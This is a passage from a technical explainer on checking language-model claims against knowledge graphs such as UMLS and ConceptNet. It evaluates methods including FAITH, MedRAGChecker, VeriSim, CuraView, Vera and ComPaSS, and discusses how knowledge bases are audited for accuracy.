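| Direct link | 1 | 0.80 |
| One entry in between, PageRank 0.005 | e^0.5 + 1 = 2.65 | 0.30 |
| One entry in between, PageRank 0.02 | e^2 + 1 = 8.39 | 0.10 |

If every *u* were 0.5 instead, each of these scores would halve.

The penalty for general entries is probably much weaker than these examples suggest. PageRank values normally add up to 1 over the whole graph, so at most 200 entries can reach 0.005. The average over 3.4 million concepts is about 0.0000003, which barely changes the sum. Unless the program rescales the values, a path with one ordinary entry in between would score 0.40 and a path with two would score 0.27, so the score for most claims would depend on the path's length and relations.

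### Indicated or contraindicated

A negative FAITH score is supposed to indicate a contradiction. Every term in the square brackets is positive, so a score can be negative only if *S* is. The formula can therefore detect a contradiction only if relations with opposite meanings have a negative similarity.

Zhou and colleagues chose this measure partly to separate "indication" from "contraindication", but such similarity scores are poor at recognising opposites. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get similar vectors because embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that the similarity mostly reflects the topic.

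*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the contradiction scored higher than the paraphrase.

These examples are whole sentences, and a prefix like "contra" may matter more in a short relation name. But a lower similarity would not be enough, because the score is negative only when the similarity is below zero. If "indicated for" and "contraindicated for" had a similarity of 0.8, the claim that a drug is indicated for a disease would score 0.80 even when UMLS records the opposite. A true claim whose evidence depends on one other entry would score at most 0.40.

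A developer can test this before using the formula, since a program can compare all of the roughly 537,000 pairs of UMLS's 1,037 relation types in minutes. The safest fix is to keep a short list of opposite relations and apply it first. If the claim uses "indicated" and a direct link is "contraindicated", the program marks the claim as contradicted, whatever the similarity.

### What a short path shows

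A short path shows that two concepts are related. Asthma and bronchiectasis are both lung diseases, so a path through "lung disease" connects them. The false claim that asthma is a symptom of bronchiectasis would get a positive score if the relations on that path were at all similar to "is a symptom of". The score would be low, but a true claim that UMLS supports only indirectly would also score low.

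UMLS is so densely connected that a path between two concepts is weak evidence for a claim linking them. Zeng and colleagues started from the concepts in questions about medical research and followed every link. Two steps reached thousands of concepts on average, and five steps reached more than a million of the 3.49 million in the release.

The links also come from vocabularies with different purposes, which UMLS connects without making them follow one set of definitions. A chain of links marked "narrower" can lead from "nervous system disorder" to heart failure, which isn't a kind of nervous system disorder, even though each link may make sense in its own vocabulary. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), which turns UMLS facts into true-or-false questions for language models, nevertheless treats those facts as clinically validated.

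FAITH's scores, like the 2015 scores, are better for choosing which claims a person should check than for deciding whether a claim is true. They are weakest on errors that confuse closely related things, such as the wrong drug from the right class, which are often the dangerous errors in medicine.

### Claims that FAITH leaves out

Leaving claims with unmatched terms out of the average can hide serious errors. Suppose an answer makes five claims. Four score 0.5, and the fifth recommends a drug that doesn't exist. UMLS has no entry for the drug, so the fifth claim is left out and the answer scores 0.5. Counting that claim as zero would lower the score to 0.4.

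Scoring a claim as zero because its drug name matches nothing in UMLS would be unfair if the drug were real but newer than the UMLS release. The fairest solution is to exclude such claims from the score, report the number excluded next to it, and have a person check the unmatched names.

Exclusion also makes models harder to compare. A model that uses standard terms has nearly all its claims scored, while one that writes in everyday language may have only its easiest claims scored.

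The number of claims that drop out depends on the linking tool. Zeng and colleagues ran two common tools, scispaCy and MetaMap, on 40 short answer options from medical exam questions and checked every link by hand.

| Tool | Links | Correct links | Options with at least one correct link |
|---|---|---|---|
| scispaCy | 122 | 46.7% | 36 of 40 |
| MetaMap | 180 | 35.6% | 40 of 40 |

The remaining links were either wrong or too general to be useful. MetaMap found correct links for every option, but a checker would have to separate them from nearly twice as many others. Short phrases are hard to link because they have little context, and the terms in an extracted claim are just as short. FAITH uses UMLS's own search service, so its error rate may differ.

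The number of concepts a tool links also depends on the UMLS release and the vocabularies chosen. With the same tool, moving from the 2020AA release to 2021AA raised the average number of linked concepts per exam question from 58 to 72. With only two vocabularies, DrugBank and the Disease Database, the average was about one. Yet 21 of the 25 studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed don't name the release they used. Those studies used UMLS to help models answer questions, but a fact-checking score is just as hard to reproduce without knowing the release.

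A language model that supplies the codes itself may make them up. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 assign SNOMED CT codes to hospital discharge summaries. A program looks up each code in the American release and sorts the failures into outdated codes, invalid codes, codes from nonstandard extensions and made-up codes. This lookup takes little enough computation to run on every code, but it doesn't catch a real code for the wrong disease.

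### How well FAITH's scores match clinicians' judgements

Zhou and colleagues tested FAITH on answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenBioLLM, a model trained on medical text. The questions came from three multiple-choice sets (MedQA, MMLU and MS-AKT) and one set of open questions (LiveQA). FAITH's average scores distinguished all five models on every set, while other measures often failed to distinguish some of them.

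FAITH's scores also barely changed when GPT-4o paraphrased each answer ten times. They typically varied by 1.4% of their average, compared with 91% for BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of words. But GPT-4o was instructed to keep the medical terms and relations unchanged, so FAITH received nearly the same claims each time. Replacing medical terms with everyday ones, such as "haemoptysis" with "bringing up blood", would have been a harder test.

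The most important evidence comes from 20 British clinicians with at least five years' experience, who rated answers to 16 MS-AKT questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the official answer key. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, the highest of any measure tested, while BLEU-4's had a correlation of 0.081.

That is a good result from a small sample. Each clinician rated five answers, and each answer had at least two ratings, so the study covered at most 50 answers. With 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.8. The clinicians rated the official answers highest and Llama 3.1's lowest, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between the three sources rather than the measure's ability to tell a good GPT-4o answer from a bad one. The rival measures included two based on language models,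 FActScore and imapScore, but not a strong model with simple instructions to grade the answer.

The clinicians also marked the worst claim in each answer that they rated below 5 out of 5 for factuality. FAITH's F1 score for finding these claims was 0.62, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of the answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring ones. How much better that is than chance depends on how many claims the answers contained. A random ranking would place the marked claim in the bottom five 25% of the time with 20 claims per answer, but 83% of the time with six.

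FAITH also did well on FactPICO, a set of 345 model-written summaries of clinical trials with expert ratings. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.61, again the highest in the comparison, and it ranked the three models that wrote the summaries in the same order as the experts. This is surprising because trials usually address unsettled questions, so UMLS often can't confirm their results. FAITH may be measuring something that correlates with accuracy, such as the use of standard terms.

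FactPICO can't show whether FAITH notices wrong doses, either. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) point out that FactPICO's ratings cover who took part, which treatments the trial compared and what the outcome was. A summary can get all of that right and still give the wrong dose.

True claims tended to score higher than false ones on two sets of health claims, HealthFC (750 claims) and BEAR-FACT (300 claims). The main text shows this as a pair of distributions but gives no error rate for any threshold.

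### Withholding answers and damaging the graph

Zhou and colleagues also used FAITH to decide when GPT-4o should decline to answer a MedQA question. They withheld between 5% and 50% of its answers, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. This improved the accuracy of the remaining answers more than withholding the answers GPT-4o was least certain about did. Retrieving facts from the graph for the low-scoring answers, instead of withholding those answers, also helped.

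The gain in accuracy is real evidence because answers are graded against the exam's answer key. The paper also reports a rise in the average FAITH score of the remaining answers, but removing the lowest scores always raises an average. Withholding half of all answers would make most chatbots useless. Sending the lowest-scoring 5% or 10% to a person is more realistic.

The same circularity affects FAITH's analysis of what GPT-4o gets wrong. Nearly half of the errors FAITH identified concerned the signs and symptoms of diseases. GPT-4o may be weak on such claims, but UMLS may also have longer paths for them, which would lower their scores even when they are true.

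Replacing UMLS with PrimeKG or OGBL-biokg, two other biomedical graphs, changed how well FAITH performed, but it still ranked the five models in the same order. Randomly deleting 20% of UMLS's entries or adding 20% more relations made FAITH worse. Deleting 20% of the relations seems to have mattered less.

The density of UMLS probably explains this pattern. If one link disappears, there is usually another route that is only slightly longer. But a false link can create a shortcut between two unrelated concepts, and the program always takes the shortest path. Deleting an entry removes every claim about that concept from the score. However, real gaps are more likely to affect new drugs and rare diseases, so a checker may do worse on those than the experiment suggests.

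### Using a graph to veto a verdict

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) checks answers that a model wrote with the help of retrieved medical papers. An NLI model estimates the probability that those papers support a claim, and a medical graph supplies a second score. The checker uses the graph score only when the two scores clearly disagree, with the text score above 0.7 and the graph score below 0.3.

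In the paper's example, a model generates the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved text doesn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous condition linked to aspirin in such children, and the NLI model scores the claim at 0.93. The score from the graph is 0.05. The checker rejects the claim because the weighted average of the two scores, taken on a logarithmic scale, is 0.18.

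The team compared two graphs. DRKG, built to find new uses for existing drugs, contained 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims. BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies that includes SNOMED CT, contained 94.2%. The table shows the share of claims in three medical models' answers that the checker marked as contradicted.

| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | Text and DRKG | Text and BioPortal | BioPortal only on clear disagreement |
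|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% | 15.7% | 13.5% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the jump for Meditron3-8B to the checker treating facts missing from DRKG as contradictions. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DRKG halved the rate for Med-Qwen2-7B. The drop in the last column is also puzzling, because a veto can only lower a claim's support and shouldn't by itself reduce the number of contradictions. A different cut-off between verdicts might explain the drop.

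These rates don't show which verdicts were right. To check that, the team compared verdicts with human labels on claims where adding the graph had reportedly changed the outcome. Agreement rose from 63.4% with text alone to 69.8%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so both versions must have given the same verdict on some of the claims. A veto still makes sense for contraindications, where a stored warning should outweigh a passage that doesn't mention the danger.

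### VeriSim's simulated patients

UMLS can also help a program compare everyday language with a patient's record. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, used it to control a simulated patient. VeriSim tests medical chatbots by having a language model play a patient who forgets dates, panics or uses vague words. The model may describe its symptoms badly, but it must not invent new ones, so a verifier checks each reply in three steps:

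1. Llama 3.1 70B splits the reply into claims and discards anything that isn't medical.
2. An embedding model trained on UMLS names and definitions finds the five closest matches among about 80,000 medical names. Each name comes with details such as a drug's class, and a label shows whether it belongs to this patient's record.
3. Llama receives the matches and the full record, and either passes each claim or marks it as a fabrication.

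In one of the paper's examples, the patient has chest pain and takes metoprolol, a beta blocker.

| What the patient says | Useful match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| My chest feels heavy | "Tightness in chest", in the record | Pass |
| I take my blood pressure pill | Metoprolol, in the record, which may treat high blood pressure | Pass |
| I take my diabetes pill | Metformin, not in the record | Fabrication |

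If a reply contains a fabrication, the model tries again, up to twice. If both retries fail, the program replaces the reply with a harmless sentence such as "I'm not sure".

A physician and a nurse labelled 79 of 200 claims as fabrications. The verifier caught 71 of these and wrongly flagged five other claims. The eight it missed involved a drug class or body part that also appeared in the record. The rules accept a drug claim if the drug belongs to the same class as one the patient takes, so the verifier would probably accept a claim that the patient above takes atenolol, another beta blocker.

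Without a verifier, 24.2% of the simulated patients' responses contained invented symptoms. A verifier without UMLS reduced this to 17.8%, and the full verifier, with UMLS, reduced it to 6.7%. The difference between the two verifiers measures the value of UMLS only if both received the patient's record. The full verifier also seems to miss more fabrications in conversation than in the test, where it missed 10%. At that rate, only about 2.4% of responses would still contain invented symptoms, unless the second attempts introduced new ones.

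VeriSim's verifier makes the closed-world assumption, which is right for a simulation because the record defines the patient, but would be risky for a real patient. If someone mentions a diabetes pill that isn't in the hospital's record, another doctor may have prescribed it, and a program that dismissed the statement as a fabrication would hide information the hospital needs.

### Claims about real patients

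A discharge summary, which tells the next doctor what happened in hospital, contains mostly claims about one patient. These claims must be checked against that patient's record, and UMLS can help only by matching terms. In *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) turned each patient's record into a small knowledge graph and graded every sentence of the summary against it.

| Grade | Evidence in the record | Example |
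|---|---|---|
| E1 | Direct support | The medication list contains the drug |
| E2 | Indirect support | The summary mentions diabetes, and the patient has long taken metformin |
| E3 | None | The summary mentions an operation that appears nowhere in the record |
| E4 | Contradiction | The summary gives aspirin 325 mg, and the record gives 81 mg |

Grade E2 needs care, because doctors also prescribe metformin for conditions such as polycystic ovary syndrome. Treating E3 as an error makes more sense here than in a general fact-check, because everything in a discharge summary should come from the record.

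In a test on 1,103 sentences about 50 patients, CuraView found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the sentences it flagged did contain one. But another language model had inserted these errors, and errors are rarer in ordinary output. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. At that rate, a checker that caught 90.9% of the errors and wrongly flagged 2% of the correct sentences would raise about three false alarms for every two errors it caught.

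A program can compare doses and test results without a language model. Zeba and colleagues split both the summary and the patient record into short statements, then compared them using fixed rules for numbers, dates and negation. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, their program had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. *Dossier: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records while Preserving Patient Privacy* describes a system that turns each claim into a database query over the patient's vital signs, medications and laboratory results. It uses biomedical knowledge graphs to find the right rows, so a claim about a beta blocker could match a row for metoprolol. The system's language model never receives the patient's records.

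Checking some of the most important claims requires both the patient's record and general medical knowledge. For example, whether a drug is safe for a patient depends on the patient's conditions and the drug's possible effects. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) tests this combination with 3,200 questions, many of which ask whether a drug is contraindicated for a patient. The worked examples pair a question whose answer is yes with one about the same patient and a different drug, whose answer is no, so a model can't do well based only on how ill the patient is.

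One of those patients is an 83-year-old woman in intensive care whose record contains no coded diagnoses. A checker would find nothing to compare with the drug's contraindications if it read only diagnosis codes, so it also has to interpret laboratory results and reports. If it finds a match, it can show the doctor the test result and the stored warning. Otherwise it should return a verdict of undecided, because the record or the graph may be incomplete.

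## Checking commonsense claims with ConceptNet and similar resources

Commonsense claims are harder to look up than a drug dose or a date of birth. Most of them describe what is normal, so an exception doesn't refute them. "People use forks for eating" is true, although many people eat with chopsticks. Exceptions also make it risky to combine stored facts. A program that combines "penguins are birds" with "birds can fly" will support the claim that penguins can fly.

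An everyday fact can appear in text in many forms. "Forks are for eating" looks much like a stored triple, but "she picked up a fork and started on the pasta" relies on the same fact without stating it.

Many obvious facts also never get written down, a problem researchers call reporting bias. People who mention buying groceries rarely add that they paid for them, so a program that collects facts from ordinary text will miss the payment. ConceptNet was meant to get around this by asking people directly. Shen and Kejriwal (2020) recount in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* that it grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, an MIT Media Lab project that collected statements from volunteers online. However, volunteers can only enter what occurs to them, so they may leave out obvious facts too.

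### A true claim and a false one

The simplest way to check a claim is to match its concepts and relation directly against ConceptNet's edges, such as (saxophone, UsedFor, jazz). If a model writes "People use saxophones for jazz", a checking program reduces "saxophones" to "saxophone", maps "use for" to UsedFor, finds the edge and marks the claim as supported. "Saxophonists often play jazz" means nearly the same, but the program would have to search under a different entry and relation.

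Suppose the model writes "People use saxophones for slicing bread". ConceptNet has no edge for this claim, and the edge about jazz doesn't conflict with it, because a thing can have many uses. Under the open-world assumption, the program leaves the claim undecided. To refute it, the program would need an edge such as (saxophone, NotUsedFor, slice bread), which nobody would think to add.

Negative edges are rare in ConceptNet. Among 4 million triples drawn at random from version 5.7, Shen and Kejriwal found 519 with the relation NotUsedFor, 72 with NotCapableOf and 44 with NotHasProperty, or about one triple in 6,300 altogether. More than a million of the others used RelatedTo, which means only that two words are connected in some way and so can't support a specific claim.

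The negative edges also don't behave like logical opposites of the positive ones. When Shen and Kejriwal turned the graph into vectors, Desires triples were almost indistinguishable from NotDesires triples, although a classifier could learn to separate them. A checker that ranks evidence by similarity could therefore confuse the two, just as it could confuse "indicated" with "contraindicated".

*NegatER* (2020) gives a reason not to count a missing edge as evidence against a claim, even though many false claims then end up undecided. Its annotators judged 1,350 statements that programs had generated as negative examples for five ConceptNet relations, including UsedFor. They labelled 74.7% of the statements made by random replacement "never true", so a checker that rejected all of those statements would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

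Random replacement also produces a lot of gibberish, which makes rejecting claims that have no matching edge look safer than it is. The annotators found statements from another method, based on the language model COMET, much more coherent, and labelled only 40.7% of them "never true". Chatbots also write coherent sentences, so a missing edge is probably even weaker evidence against their claims than the first figure suggests.

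### How noisy ConceptNet is

*From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* (Young, 2022), a thesis on dialogue systems, reports that people judged 15.5% of ConceptNet's assertions to be false or vague. The figure comes from an evaluation by ConceptNet's own developers, who put a random sample of assertions on a website for 48 hours and invited people by email and social media to rate them. They received ratings for 1,888 assertions, or 1,193 without the "don't know" answers, and put the overall accuracy at about 79%. The remaining 21% is higher than the thesis's 15.5%, probably because the thesis leaves out assertions that people rated as "garbled nonsense".

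Neither number is an error rate for the version researchers use today. At the time, ConceptNet had 12.5 million edges, about a third of its later size, and a different mix of sources. The developers also included only half of the translations and a quarter of the DBpedia facts in the sample, because there were so many of both. Those two sources got very good ratings, so the full collection was probably more accurate than the sample.

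The ratings also depended on how the facts were presented. People often rated facts from WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by experts, as nonsense. One such fact, about "white" as a name for certain food fishes, was true but baffling without context. Low ratings were more justified for statements that a program had extracted from Wikipedia's text, such as "Critics have seen Jake", which means nothing outside its original article.

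A bad edge produces a wrong "supported" verdict only when a model makes the same false claim, so the share of such verdicts should be lower than the share of bad edges. Stereotypes are an exception because both volunteers and language models tend to repeat them.

Gaps in ConceptNet matter more than its noise. Its FAQ page responds to the complaint that facts are missing with "This will always be true." According to Shen and Kejriwal, version 5.7 has 0.83 entries for every edge. Each edge has two ends, so the average entry appears in only about 2.4 edges, and some of those are links to outside web pages.

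### What the weights measure

An edge's weight reflects how many sources back it and how much the developers trust those sources. In ConceptNet 4, contributors' votes on a statement determined its reliability score, and users filtered statements by this score. The program in *A semantic network-based evolutionary algorithm for computational creativity* (2014), for example, ignored every statement below a minimum score and gave facts from WordNet the maximum of 10.

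Dividing a ConceptNet weight by 10 would not give the probability that a statement is true, because the weight depends on how often people think of the statement. An obvious fact may have a weight of 1.0 because only one volunteer entered it, while a popular misconception can receive many votes.

In the original design of ConceptNet 5, a negative score meant that the sources counted against a statement. The developers warned that this did not make the opposite true, since the statement might be irrelevant or meaningless.

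A developer who needs probabilities can estimate them by sampling, say, 100 edges from each range of weights and having people judge whether they are true. If people judge 90 of the 100 edges with weights above 2 to be true, 0.9 is a reasonable estimate for that range. Without such a test, the weights are useful only for choosing which edges to inspect first.

### ATOMIC, COMET and ACCENT

ConceptNet deals mainly with objects and their uses, so it is little help in checking claims about how people behave. ATOMIC is a collection of everyday if-then facts about events, such as what a person is likely to feel or want after receiving a compliment. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020) found very little overlap between the two. The paper also presents ATOMIC 2020, a larger collection that contains all of ATOMIC and just under half of ConceptNet.

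COMET is a language model trained on such a collection to complete facts the collection lacks. Given an event and a relation, it generates likely endings. This deals with much of the wording problem, because the event doesn't have to match a stored entry. But people accepted only 74.5% of the facts one version generated after training on ConceptNet, and 64.1% after training on ATOMIC. A generated fact also has no contributor or source.

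Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ACCENT*, used COMET to score chatbot replies. Suppose one speaker says "I failed my driving test" and the chatbot replies "You must be thrilled!" ACCENT would handle the exchange roughly as follows:

1. It extracts an event tuple, which links an event to a reaction or to another event. Here the tuple is (fail a driving test, feels, thrilled).
2. It gives COMET the first two parts and gets back several possible endings, such as "sad" and "disappointed".
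3. It compares "thrilled" with those endings. The poor match gives the tuple, and therefore the reply, a low score.

The team also created the first public set of dialogues with human ratings for this kind of common sense. ACCENT's scores correlated better with those ratings than earlier measures did, although there was little competition in 2023.

The method can give reasonable replies low scores. Someone who never wanted to drive might feel relieved to fail, but a reply that says so scores low if COMET doesn't generate "relieved" or something close to it. The method treats an ending that COMET didn't rate as likely much as the closed-world assumption treats a missing fact.

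### Vera

*VERA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used commonsense resources only as training material. The model, Vera, takes a statement and returns a plausibility score between 0 and 1. It retrieves no evidence, so the score depends only on the statement and the model's parameters.

Vera learned from about 7 million true and false statements. Roughly 6 million came from ATOMIC 2020 and GenericsKB, a collection of general statements. A program created the false ones by replacing the subject of each true statement with three random subjects. The team acknowledges that some of these may be true by accident, as *NegatER*'s annotators found with their own random replacements. The other 400,000 or so came from 19 sets of exam-style questions, with each right answer turned into a true statement and each wrong answer into a false one. Vera trained on the larger, noisier part first, then on the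 questions, which worked better than mixing the two.

Vera was trained to label each statement correctly, rank the true statement above the false ones from the same question, and give statements with the same label similar vectors. The ranking should help when a sensible claim and a silly one differ by a single word.

Early versions were overconfident, so the team added a correction. If *z* is the model's raw output, the score is

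*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

where *T* is a constant chosen to make the scores match how often Vera is right on a set of labelled statements. With a raw output of 3, the score would be 0.95 if *T* were 1 and 0.82 if *T* were 2. The correction leaves the order of the statements unchanged, and it doesn't move any of them across the 0.5 threshold between true and false. But it gives the score a meaning that a ConceptNet weight lacks: among similar statements with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be true.

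The table shows accuracy on commonsense questions. The first column covers question sets used to train Vera, but the test questions were not in its training data.

| Model | Sets used in training | Similar new sets | Less similar new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 85.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Flan-T5 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.4% | 71.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 77.4% | 70.3% |

Vera beat GPT-4 despite having only about 5 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues note that they may have underestimated GPT-4, because OpenAI did not give them access to its raw scores for each possible answer.

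They also tried Vera on mistakes people had noticed in ChatGPT's output. In one, ChatGPT reasoned that a marble would sink in mercury because it is much less dense than mercury. No single triple about marbles would expose that error, since the premise is true and only the conclusion is wrong. In this preliminary test, Vera caught 74% of the errors, and 91% of the statements it flagged were wrong. The second figure would be lower in ordinary output, where errors are rarer.

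### Graded plausibility

Many everyday claims are more or less plausible rather than simply true or false. In *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether programs could rank such claims in the same order as the reference data, for example by putting black above green as a colour for penguins. They compared ACCENT, COMET and Vera with ordinary language models and with their own method, ComPaSS.

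ComPaSS compares a model's sentence vectors and needs no extra training. It adds a detail to a plain sentence, turning "There is a penguin" into "There is a black penguin". If the detail is normal, the meaning should hardly change, so the two vectors should be close. The vector for "There is a green penguin" should be further from the plain sentence's vector.

The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column comes from 55 questions about everyday situations, each with several acceptable answers that people ranked by preference.

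| Method | Colour | Shape | Material | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| COMET | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.26 | – |
| Vera | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2-7B, asked directly | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, from word probabilities | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| ComPaSS with Qwen2-7B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| ComPaSS with EVA-CLIP, trained on images and text | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

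ACCENT's low scores for objects are unsurprising because it was designed for events in dialogue. Vera, which was trained on 7 million statements, was slightly ahead of the plain language models on colour but behind the best of them on shape and material. With only 55 everyday questions, the gap between Vera and Mistral is too small to mean much. COMET has less than a tenth as many parameters as these language models but did better on shape than any of them did without ComPaSS, so the resources were still of some use.

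Reporting bias affects language models as well as knowledge bases. People seldom mention that a sheep is white, but "black sheep" is a common idiom. When Cui and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the likely colours of a sheep, both ranked black too high. Models trained on images did better, presumably because a photograph shows a sheep's colour whether or not anyone would mention it.

In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models on a finer distinction. They built sets of four sentences for psychology experiments, changing only who performs an action. In one set, somebody is catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. Eight student researchers rated 30 such sets from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible).

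| Intended grade | Person catching the ball | Average rating, all 30 sets | Sentences GPT-5.1 graded as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly plausible | Goalie | 1.21 | 28 of 30 |
| Somewhat plausible | Referee | 1.89 | 9 of 30 |
| Somewhat implausible | Hockey player | 2.58 | 17 of 30 |
| Clearly implausible | Ballerina | 3.86 | 28 of 30 |

GPT-5.1 gave the expected grade to 68% of the sentences, but people also disagreed about the middle grades. GPT-5.1 agreed with the students about as much as they agreed with each other. Its agreement with them averaged 0.530, and their agreement with each other averaged 0.529, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

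How the researchers used a model mattered at least as much as its size. They instructed each judge model to argue for one grade higher and one grade lower before deciding. Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, got 58% right, while scores based on the word probabilities of the much larger Qwen3-30B reached 48% at best. Cui and colleagues had found no consistent advantage in asking a model directly, but they used older models and simpler instructions.

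Combining judges didn't help with the hardest cases. On the "somewhat implausible" sentences, a majority vote of the six best configurations got 48% right, compared with 57% for the best one alone. All 11 configurations got the same five sentences wrong.

### Model judgement or a stored record

The idea of replacing these resources with a language model predates Vera. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took the volunteers' sentences behind some of ConceptNet's facts, hid one word in each, and tested whether models could supply it. BERT-large recovered more of the missing words than the other models they tried. They argued that language models need no fixed list of relations and no human labelling. But a checker has to recognise false sentences, which is harder than completing true ones.

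The case for using a language model as the judge is now much stronger. A model can handle a claim in any wording, use the surrounding text, and reject the claim about saxophones and bread, which a lookup leaves undecided. STRIVE did not test Vera or ConceptNet, so it doesn't measure how much better current models are than either. Still, if a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, there is little room for improvement, at least on sentences like these.

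One argument for stored records is that people can inspect them. Someone who doubts a result from ConceptNet can read the edge and see the sentence it was based on and whether it came from a dictionary, a volunteer or an online game. If the edge is wrong, they can delete it, as the developers did with the offensive links they filtered out of ConceptNet 5.8, and the correction applies to every later check. Nobody can remove the association between sheep and black from GPT-4 as precisely. Vera has no records to inspect either, although some of its training data came from collections that have them.

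This advantage is smaller than it is for Wikidata or UMLS. The source of an everyday fact is often just a person who typed it in, which is weak authority for anything a reader doubts. There is also nothing to inspect when ConceptNet has no edge for a claim, as with nearly all false claims. An audit would therefore mostly examine why ConceptNet supported true statements.

For most projects, a strong language model should judge everyday claims, with ConceptNet as an optional second source. The program can save the model's name, instructions and reasons with each verdict, along with any matching ConceptNet edge it finds. This record lets somebody else repeat the check and see where they disagree, but it doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

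The judge should also grade how plausible a claim is instead of returning true or false. A checker can report clearly implausible claims as probable errors and send somewhat implausible ones to a person. If two people disagree about whether a hockey player could plausibly catch the ball, the checker should leave the claim undecided.

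## How far the verdicts can be trusted

A checker can give a wrong verdict because the stored fact is false or out of date, because the fact is missing, or because the checker misread the claim. Each problem needs a different repair, but an overall score doesn't show which problem occurred.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4.1 generate factual claims about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. A program compared 76 of these claims with Wikidata. It confirmed 36, contradicted 26, found nothing for 13 and couldn't handle the relation in the last one. Taken at face value, these verdicts give an error rate of 42%, or 26 of the 62 claims that the program confirmed or contradicted.

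The two researchers then read the 26 contradictions and found that 24 came from linking a name to the wrong entry. For example, a search for "Hamlet" returned the 1948 film, so the program rejected the claim that Shakespeare wrote the play. At most two of the 62 facts, about 3%, were actually false.

### Audits of stored facts

People have to check a sample of a knowledge base's facts to find out how often it is wrong. The YAGO and DBpedia samples in FactCheck, the benchmark from Shami and colleagues, come from two such audits. Crowdworkers found 99% of the YAGO facts correct, and a mix of experts and laypeople, at least three per fact, found 85% of the DBpedia facts correct.

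The DBpedia facts come from the October 2015 edition and cover far more kinds of relation than YAGO's, so these figures don't show that YAGO is the better source today.

A wrong stored value can confirm a false claim if the tested model makes the same mistake, but more often it contradicts a true claim. If 15% of the values a checker relied on were wrong, and each relation allowed only one value, the checker would reject about 15% of true claims even if it made no mistakes itself.

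### How auditors choose facts

Auditors usually work in small batches. After each batch, they calculate the share of correct facts so far and a 95% interval around it, and stop when the interval is narrow enough. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) uses the common limit of five percentage points on either side.

Checking several facts about one subject takes less time than checking the same number of facts about different subjects, because the annotator has to identify the subject only once. The paper allows 45 seconds for identifying each subject and 25 seconds for checking each fact. The program therefore picks subjects with probability proportional to their number of facts, then draws up to three facts about each.

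The Bayesian interval is the shortest range that contains 95% of the auditors' updated distribution for the accuracy. If they start with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution and find that *t* of *n* facts are correct, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *t*, *b* + *n* − *t*). The formula needs an adjustment when several facts share a subject, because their errors tend to occur together.

A five-point limit on the margin of error is too loose for a very accurate knowledge base. With a flat prior (*a* = *b* = 1) and independent facts, an audit can stop after 28 correct facts in a row, when the interval runs from 90% to 100%. The knowledge base's error rate might then be 1% or 8%, which makes a large difference to how many false alarms a checker raises. If accuracy is 99%, narrowing the margin to one point takes nearly 400 facts.

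Marchesin and colleagues use language models to reduce the number of facts that people have to check:

1. Four models judge from memory whether each fact is true, and the program averages their votes for each subject.
2. The program sorts the subjects into up to ten groups with similar averages.
3. It samples from each group in proportion to the number of facts in it, and people check the sampled facts.
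4. It combines the groups' results, weighted by size.

If the models' votes are informative, the facts within each group are mostly right or mostly wrong, so a small sample represents the group well. The models only guide the sampling, so uninformative votes make the audit take longer but don't bias it.

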